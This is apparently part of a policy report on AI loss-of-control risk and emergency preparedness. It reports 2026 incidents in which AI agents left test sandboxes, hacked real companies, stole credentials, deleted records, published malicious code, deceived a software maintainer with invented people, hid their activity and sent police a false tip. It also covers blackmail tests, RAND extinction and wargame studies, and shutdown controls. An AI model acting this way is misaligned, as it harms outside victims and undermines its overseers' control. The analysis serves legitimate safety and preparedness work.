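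Some decisions don't depend on knowing exactly how likely loss of control is. One of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. The difference would still matter to a county with a small budget, which has to weigh spending on AI against spending on floods. But if a national government is deciding whether to fund a few exercises and some independent testing, the spending is probably worthwhile under any plausible estimate.

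## Can serious harm begin without a human attacker?

In 2026, AI agents broke into companies that nobody had told them to attack, so an attack can begin without a human attacker. So far, no attack of this kind has done really serious harm. The known damage from the 2026 break-ins was small, and the most expensive cyberattacks on record all had people behind them.

Serious harm can begin by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, more than almost any deliberate cyberattack has cost. Security specialists know that accidents can do this much damage, but they build their threat models on the narrower assumption that a person sent anything that probes a network for weaknesses, gets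 in and copies data. The CrowdStrike failure doesn't contradict that assumption, because a faulty update doesn't look for another way in when the first one fails.

### Four questions about an attack

When a gang locks a hospital's files for money, the same people set the goal, choose the hospital, choose the program that locks the files, and want the hospital to suffer enough to pay. The police therefore have only one group to identify.

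With an AI agent, it helps to ask about each separately:

- Who set the goal?
- Who chose the target?
- Who chose the means?
- Who wanted the harm?

A person may have set an AI agent's goal and done nothing else. Saying that the agent "chose" a target means only that no person's instructions named the target. The agent need not have desires, so it is possible that nobody wanted the harm.

Each answer has a different use. Whoever set the goal can usually cancel the task. A company that knows how attackers choose targets can judge whether it is likely to be attacked, and if it knows their means, it can decide which defences to buy. The threat of prison is useful only if somebody wanted the harm.

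### The break-ins of summer 2026

OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its agents had been taking a hacking test with 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, but agents that were stuck began leaving each other messages and looking for answers on the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. On 9 July, one agent broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Over the next few days, the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data.

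By then, most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating in a simpler way. They carried on, in many cases for days, because they had read that the test also checked how a solver found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

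OpenAI was slow to notice. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related fault on 5 July didn't know about the messages. A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, ten days after the break-in at Modal. By then Hugging Face had announced an intrusion. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) quotes the announcement as calling it "different from anything we had handled before". At the end of July, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026), OpenAI said the incident had affected more outside organisations than it had first reported.

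OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Within a day it had found that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that neither of the two victims the company had managed to contact had noticed the break-ins. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that it had found in August.

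All four incidents began with an exercise in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's computers. Claude was told it had no internet access, but somebody had set up the tests wrongly and it did. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Another published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it realised the target was real.

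Meta reported a similar case in early August. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's statement that a "misconfiguration" had let a model reach the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's service. The test was run by Irregular, the contractor whose test environments also appeared in Anthropic's July report. Because both companies' incidents partly reflect this contractor's mistakes, they are not fully independent evidence about how AI models behave.

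On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, detected a case in its own testing. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times and had deliberately given the agents internet access. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

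### A false tip about a murder

In all of these cases, people had told the agents to hack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes incidents in which they had not. Claude models ran commands on other people's servers, submitted a sensitive form and got round restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that these incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins.

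The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page had no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

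The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

One false tip in a spam folder does almost no harm. But the same model could have filled in the same form on a thousand pages, while a human prankster usually gets bored or caught before sending that many tips. Detectives can't ignore a thousand plausible tips about real murders.

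| Incident | When it happened | Known damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Modal and Hugging Face | From 9 July | Credentials and limited private data taken | 10 days until OpenAI's alert, after early signs in May |
| Claude models in four incidents | From January | User data copied, records deleted, malicious program run on 15 systems | Up to about seven months |
| Meta's model | Before early August | Meta promised a report | Not clear |
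| Agents in AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | None found | Up to three days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip | 18 July | One tip marked as spam | 81 days until the police knew |

### Who did what

| Case | Who set the goal? | Who chose the target? | Who chose the means? | Who wanted the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang that locks a hospital's files | The gang | The gang | The gang | The gang |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | The agents | The agents | Nobody |
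| Attack on the company with the same name | Anthropic and its contractor | Claude, which assumed it was part of the exercise | Claude | Nobody |
| Malicious program in the software library | Anthropic and its contractor | Nobody, since anyone could install it | Claude | Nobody |
| Invented people in AISI's test | AISI | The agent | The agent | Nobody |
| False tip to the police | Anthropic, loosely | Random selection | Claude | Nobody |

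In every 2026 incident in this table, people supplied little more than a goal. Most of them had asked for an attack, though, so it is fair to object that this is nothing new. If a shell lands in a village during an army's live-fire exercise, nobody attacked the village, but somebody decided to fire shells. That comparison fits the company with the unlucky name quite well. It fits Hugging Face less well, because some agents wrote in their reasoning that the target was outside their task and then carried on. It doesn't fit the false tip at all, because Anthropic had not asked for anything aggressive.

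These incidents weren't innocent mistakes, even though the last column lists "Nobody". In July, Anthropic said that its incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew the claim about Claude's belief, because Claude's reasoning had favoured that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Researchers had rerun the malicious-program case with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behaviour reckless, which seems the right word, since recklessness doesn't require an intent to harm.

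### Harm that people intend

Most harm involving AI still has a person behind it. The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. In both campaigns, people supplied all four answers and ChatGPT helped with the writing.

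Criminals use AI in much the same way. In August 2025, Anthropic described one who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, and had sometimes demanded more than $500,000 to keep it private. That November, the company disclosed that a Chinese state group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work. The spies wanted the information, set the goal and picked the targets, while Claude chose many of the methods. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that the company can't rely on a model to refuse such requests, because people can get round any model's restrictions. Anthropic caught the operation by looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

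Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. This low share supports the traditional security view that a weakness is harmless until somebody uses it, but at a constant share, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of the 2025 total.

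Attackers' limited time also tends to affect which flaws matter. A criminal who can make a living from 20 well-known flaws has no reason to study the other 99,980. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have that reason to stop at well-known flaws, and they used ones that nobody had recorded yet. If such agents become common, we may find that the 1.4% depended on human attackers being lazy or busy.

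Internet crime causes far greater financial losses than the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, mostly from frauds that didn't need AI. Rooprai and Saini wrote in August that the incidents at the three companies had caused no reported damage. That slightly understates the harm, because investigations and deleted records cost money. Nobody has published a total, but it is surely tiny beside $16.6 billion.

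Past damage is a fair guide to what a company should spend its security budget on next year, but a much worse guide to how dangerous the agents were, for two reasons. Millions of people have had decades to commit computer crime, whereas these agents ran in a few laboratories for a few months. The agents were also looking for something worthless to anyone else. At Hugging Face, they had enough access to do great harm, and they used it to look for the answers to a test. An extortionist with the same access would probably have cost the company much more.

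An agent can also make things easier for human attackers. OpenAI found that some of its agents had copied private data from Hugging Face into a public collection, where anybody could have taken it. If a criminal had used that data, the attacker would have been human, but the agents would already have done the hard part by making the data public.

### Do models pursue goals of their own?

These incidents would be more worrying if the agents had been pursuing aims nobody gave them. The clearest examples of that still come from contrived tests. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models disobeyed a user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. It had earlier found models resorting to blackmail in invented office scenarios, and has since reported substantial progress against that behaviour. Researchers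 write such scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so they show what a model can do under pressure but provide little evidence of how often it would do so in a real office.

There is less evidence outside such scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found models too weak for loss of control, but it came out in February, months before the break-ins became public. In September, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 481 million records of its models at work and found no other incidents as serious as the four. It also found no sign that the models in those four had pursued goals beyond the assigned task, cooperated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

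The OpenAI and AISI cases are less reassuring. OpenAI describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. One wrote that it had "diverged". This is close to what we would expect from instrumental convergence, though the agents began with a task that people set, and access to computers is obviously useful in a hacking test. In AISI's test, when somebody publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The model was Claude Mythos 5, which had also published the malicious program in the software library, so the lack of concealment in Anthropic's four incidents doesn't show that the model never conceals anything.

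AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. It had not previously seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. But it couldn't say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. AISI's account is valuable because AISI is independent of the developers, but it was also explaining a failure of its own test.

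Other independent evidence is arriving slowly. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, notes that two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the same day as OpenAI. Their reports examined why the models had behaved as they did. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and records.

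There is now good evidence that models sometimes use unwanted means in the real world, but only hints that they pursue unwanted goals there. The distinction makes no practical difference to a company whose records an agent has deleted. It matters much more for permanent loss of control, because an agent that is only trying to finish a task has no use for its access once the task is over. However, a task may not have a clear end. OpenAI's agents kept attacking after they had the answer because they misjudged what would count as finishing.

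### Minor faults, or a missing category?

A security manager could reasonably see all this as a series of minor faults. People had switched off safeguards for the tests, left internet connections open and set tasks that were almost impossible. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents in AISI's test how they were allowed to use the internet. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the Hugging Face test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

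Newer models also seem to behave better. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. The later models did so only after writing, correctly, that the situation was a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

The measured rate of this behaviour depends greatly on the conditions. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of AISI's test, or about one in five. In every run, AISI had set a very hard task and left the internet open. The lower rate should not reassure a business that plans to give a capable agent a difficult job and a web browser, because doing so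 might easily recreate AISI's conditions.

The claim that people found and contained these faults is only partly true. Anthropic went looking because of an announcement by OpenAI, which came after Hugging Face had caught the intruder. Two of Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. We also know only about the organisations that searched their records and published the results, and many more organisations run agents.

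Even if the faults were minor, that would bear only on the severity of the harm, and the threat model would still be incomplete. An engineer who leaves a connection open has made a mistake but hasn't attacked anyone. Someone or something else then has to find the connection, pick a victim and break in, and in these cases no person did. Even minor faults can therefore show that a break-in doesn't require a human attacker.

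### How much of the assumption survives

The assumption that people cause most of the serious harm holds up well. A hospital that has to prioritise between extortionists and runaway AI agents should still defend itself against extortionists first, and many of the same defences will help against both. The evidence supports that ranking for the next year or two but not for 2035, because it is based on what agents have done so far, and they have had little time and little reason to do damage.

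A person set the agents to work in every case we know about. That gives investigators somewhere to start and courts someone to hold responsible, however insurers define an attacker. It helps the victim less. OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face at any time, but its security staff didn't know about it for ten days after the first outside break-in.

An attack can happen without anyone wanting to attack. A specialist who assumes otherwise will look for people with a grudge against the company or something to gain from robbing it. In June 2026, a careful specialist at Hugging Face could have listed criminals, spies and bored teenagers, but would probably have left out an AI developer whose agents were stuck on a test. She would have done better to ask what the company had that might help someone else's agent finish a job.

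## Would existing defences and emergency response be enough?

Existing defences would probably be enough to stop an AI agent like those that broke into Hugging Face, but probably not a more capable system that had spread widely and resisted removal.

All three professions assume that damage can be limited. Emergency managers expect help from places the disaster hasn't reached, and security specialists expect to disconnect the affected computers and restore clean copies. Insurers cap what they will pay, though this doesn't limit the damage itself. The least demanding version of the assumption is that somebody would survive, and researchers at RAND tested that version in 2025.

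### Could an AI system kill everyone?

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

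They concluded that some people would survive even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland.

Disease worried the team more. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The researchers thought an even deadlier attack was probably possible, but an AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves and keep itself running after the people who maintain power stations and data centres had died. The team couldn't rule out extinction by this route or tell whether it was likely.

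The last threat was geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, but certain industrial gases trap far more heat and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the researchers as calling this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove their hypothesis. However, they found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

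In each case, the AI system would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the relevant physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to survive without human maintenance

The team concluded that a system lacking any one of the four would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Extinction would therefore be immensely hard to cause, but not impossible.

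Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, because people care a lot about its likely benefits. This is a reasonable position, but it doesn't follow from the study, which examined how hard it would be to kill everyone, not AI's potential benefits. Vermeer recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful warming gases and better pandemic surveillance.

### A system that was already in power

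The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group concerned with threats to human survival, objected that people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI system that took power in a similar way could cause human extinction later, at its own pace and by whatever method it chose.

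This is a serious objection to treating RAND's findings as reassuring. A system already in power would control the chemical plants and have little reason to hide. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI system would need some comparable way to enforce its orders. The occupation ended after five years because armies arrived from outside, and no such help could come if an AI system held power everywhere.

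The Observatory also objects that a very intelligent system might find a method the researchers didn't consider. This is true of any list of methods, so we can't use it to estimate how likely such a method is.

For an emergency manager, the survival of the species is a very low standard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people in a county of 100,000 would leave ten alive. One reader of the Observatory's criticism suggested asking sceptics how many people an AI system could kill at most. Even a sceptic who rules out extinction by answering "a few thousand" is describing a disaster that any county would want to prepare for.

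### Nobody has agreed when it becomes an emergency

Other RAND researchers looked at preparedness for less extreme events. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing loss of control or responding to it. They didn't agree on how to define it, which AI abilities could cause it, or which warning signs were best. There was also no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response, comparable to the river height at which a flood manager can order an evacuation.

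Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, because people can modify and run them without telling anyone.

Somani and colleagues consider ordinary security tools essential but possibly insufficient. These include firewalls, which block unwanted connections, and programs that look for malicious software or suspicious activity on each computer. Such defences work well against an intruder who behaves unlike the staff, but an AI agent that logs in with a real password and uses the same tools as the company's engineers might not set off an alarm. If it gains control of many computers before anyone notices, isolating one of them will achieve little.

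In the 2026 break-ins, Hugging Face caught its intruder, but two victims of Anthropic's models noticed nothing. A system that tried to hide might be harder to catch. Many companies are also still working out how to supervise their own agents. In a Deloitte survey cited by Jackson, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues had already pointed out some of these gaps in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), noting that the US government's National Preparedness Report didn't include AI risks. They proposed an AI emergency unit, a hotline with trained staff and regular drills. In their hypothetical loss-of-control emergency, national security officials have heard of the danger and don't dismiss it, but think China and AI-enabled weapons are more urgent. Officials in the 2026 survey ranked threats similarly.

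### What players found hard in a simulated crisis

RAND has also simulated a loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. Fifty people played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

At the start of the game, a cyberattack has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate and have no known motive.

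The players struggled most with not knowing who had attacked. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both, and a wrong guess could have started a war with a country whose help they needed. Even in the Hugging Face case, it took days to work out whose agents were responsible.

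The players also wanted to switch off the dangerous machines but leave the others running. Nobody had a list of the dangerous ones or knew whether the government could shut them down. Private companies owned most of the systems, and some of the manufacturers were abroad. When players tried to decide which infrastructure to protect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

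Players in one session realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet links needed to coordinate a response. In two sessions, players argued about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Many players concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. They reached that conclusion partly because, in the scenario, the agents had already spread around the world before the players could act. Smith and colleagues set the crisis in late 2025 or early 2026, and nothing on that scale happened then. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about how likely such a crisis is, but it gives good reason to doubt that officials could improvise a response.

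It is also weak evidence about emergency managers. Smith and colleagues invited current officials from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, but they don't mention the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Its staff might have had more to offer on backup supplies and public warnings.

European officials had similar trouble with a simulated case of misuse. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what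 its developer told them. An agreed threshold and a team able to examine models would therefore help even a government that expects only misuse.

### Extremely costly or impossible

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University thinks governments should make separate plans based on how hard it would be to regain control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, he uses the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible".

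If losing control of an AI system would be extremely harmful, a government needs a response plan. Officials have to contain the system by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks or power. They then have to remove the system before they restore those services, or the emergency may start again. Full recovery is possible only after these steps.

The plan also depends on whether the system is resisting. If thousands of trading agents set off a chain reaction that nobody intended, an automatic cut-out can stop it, just as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install such cut-outs now without much political difficulty. If a system is actively working against people, he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. Senior officials would have to authorise each measure, and would keep it in place until they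 were confident the danger was over.

A severe response can itself do enormous damage. Suppose disconnecting a region's data centres would certainly stop an escaped system but would cost $20 billion. If officials see a 30% chance that the system will otherwise do $50 billion of damage, the expected loss is $15 billion, so they would wait. But if hospitals, banks and food suppliers could work offline for a few days, the shutdown might cost only $8 billion, and officials would have good reason to act. Spending on ordinary backups could therefore make it easier to contain an AI system.

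The most drastic measures might not work at all. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines several last-resort options, and Vermeer told Vox that people are too quick to treat such "wild options" as viable.

If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so a government has to spend the money beforehand. The aim is to make regaining control possible, even if it would still be extremely costly. For example, power stations could keep manual shutdown controls that no software can override. Gruetzemacher argues that these controls would rely on physical and mathematical limits, so nobody would have to outsmart the AI system.

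That argument is sensible, but it makes a large assumption, which he states, that systems now considered secure would remain secure against a superintelligent AI. An AI might also persuade the people who control access to those systems. Gruetzemacher would ask experts to list every way a case considered impossible could happen, though any they missed would remain open. He admits that it isn't clear which organisation could manage such a large task.

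His framework also leaves out detection, which was slow in several of the 2026 incidents. No response can begin before somebody notices.

### China's four phases

China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides every emergency into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each.

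| Phase | Example for an earthquake | Suggested measure for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Building codes | Developers decide in advance what precautions each dangerous ability requires |
| Monitoring and early warning | Seismic sensors | Regular tests of models, and checks for models copying themselves in data centres |
| Response and rescue | Search teams | Developers suspend access to the model and report to regulators |
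| Recovery and reconstruction | Rebuilding | Investigations that don't assign blame, and exercises based on past incidents |

Guidelines that China issued in September 2025 also sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. As written, they come closer to an agreed threshold than anything Somani and colleagues had found two months earlier.

But the Chinese system is less prepared for loss of control than the list suggests. Zhang and colleagues say that current rules mostly concern harmful content and security breaches. A separate national framework names loss of control, but it isn't binding. When the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in China in early 2026, regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned companies and government agencies, partly because it might delete important data. This tested how fast they could issue a warning, but not whether they could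 stop a system that resisted removal.

Many of the proposed precautions also depend on developers keeping their promises. Twenty companies agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety policies, but Zhang and colleagues report that eight had failed to do so. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

China and the United States would probably also need each other's help, since an AI system could copy itself to servers in both countries. In all four of RAND's sessions, players wanted a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. They thought it would be hard to set one up during the crisis.

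### Where resilience helps

Some preparations are worthwhile even if loss of control never happens. Suppose storing extra hospital fuel costs a county $1 million a year. If there is a 4% yearly chance of a long blackout, and the fuel would prevent $50 million of harm in one, it prevents an average of $2 million of harm a year, so the county should buy it even if AI adds no risk. If AI adds another percentage point to the chance of a blackout, the average rises to $2.5 million.

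At the national level, players in RAND's exercise favoured stronger defences around critical infrastructure and military communications because these would help against China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. Vermeer's recommendations on pandemics and nuclear weapons have the same advantage.

The value of more specialised preparations does depend on how likely a disaster is. Suppose a national team to analyse escaped AI systems costs $20 million a year and could reduce the losses from a $10 billion disaster by $1 billion. The team would pay for itself only if the chance of such a disaster was at least 2% a year. If it also helped with criminal misuse, as the European exercises suggest it could, a lower chance would be enough.

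Resilience is least useful if people permanently lose control. One expert quoted by Imagining the Digital Future calls all other resilience efforts "meaningless if humanity goes extinct". They would not help after extinction, but some could make it less likely, for example by making officials more willing to order a costly shutdown in time.

Some forms of resilience could also help an escaped AI system. Data centres have their own generators, and networks can send traffic around a broken link. These measures keep hospital records available in a storm, and they might also keep the AI system running. Planners who add backup power to a data centre should also make sure that staff can switch that power off by hand.
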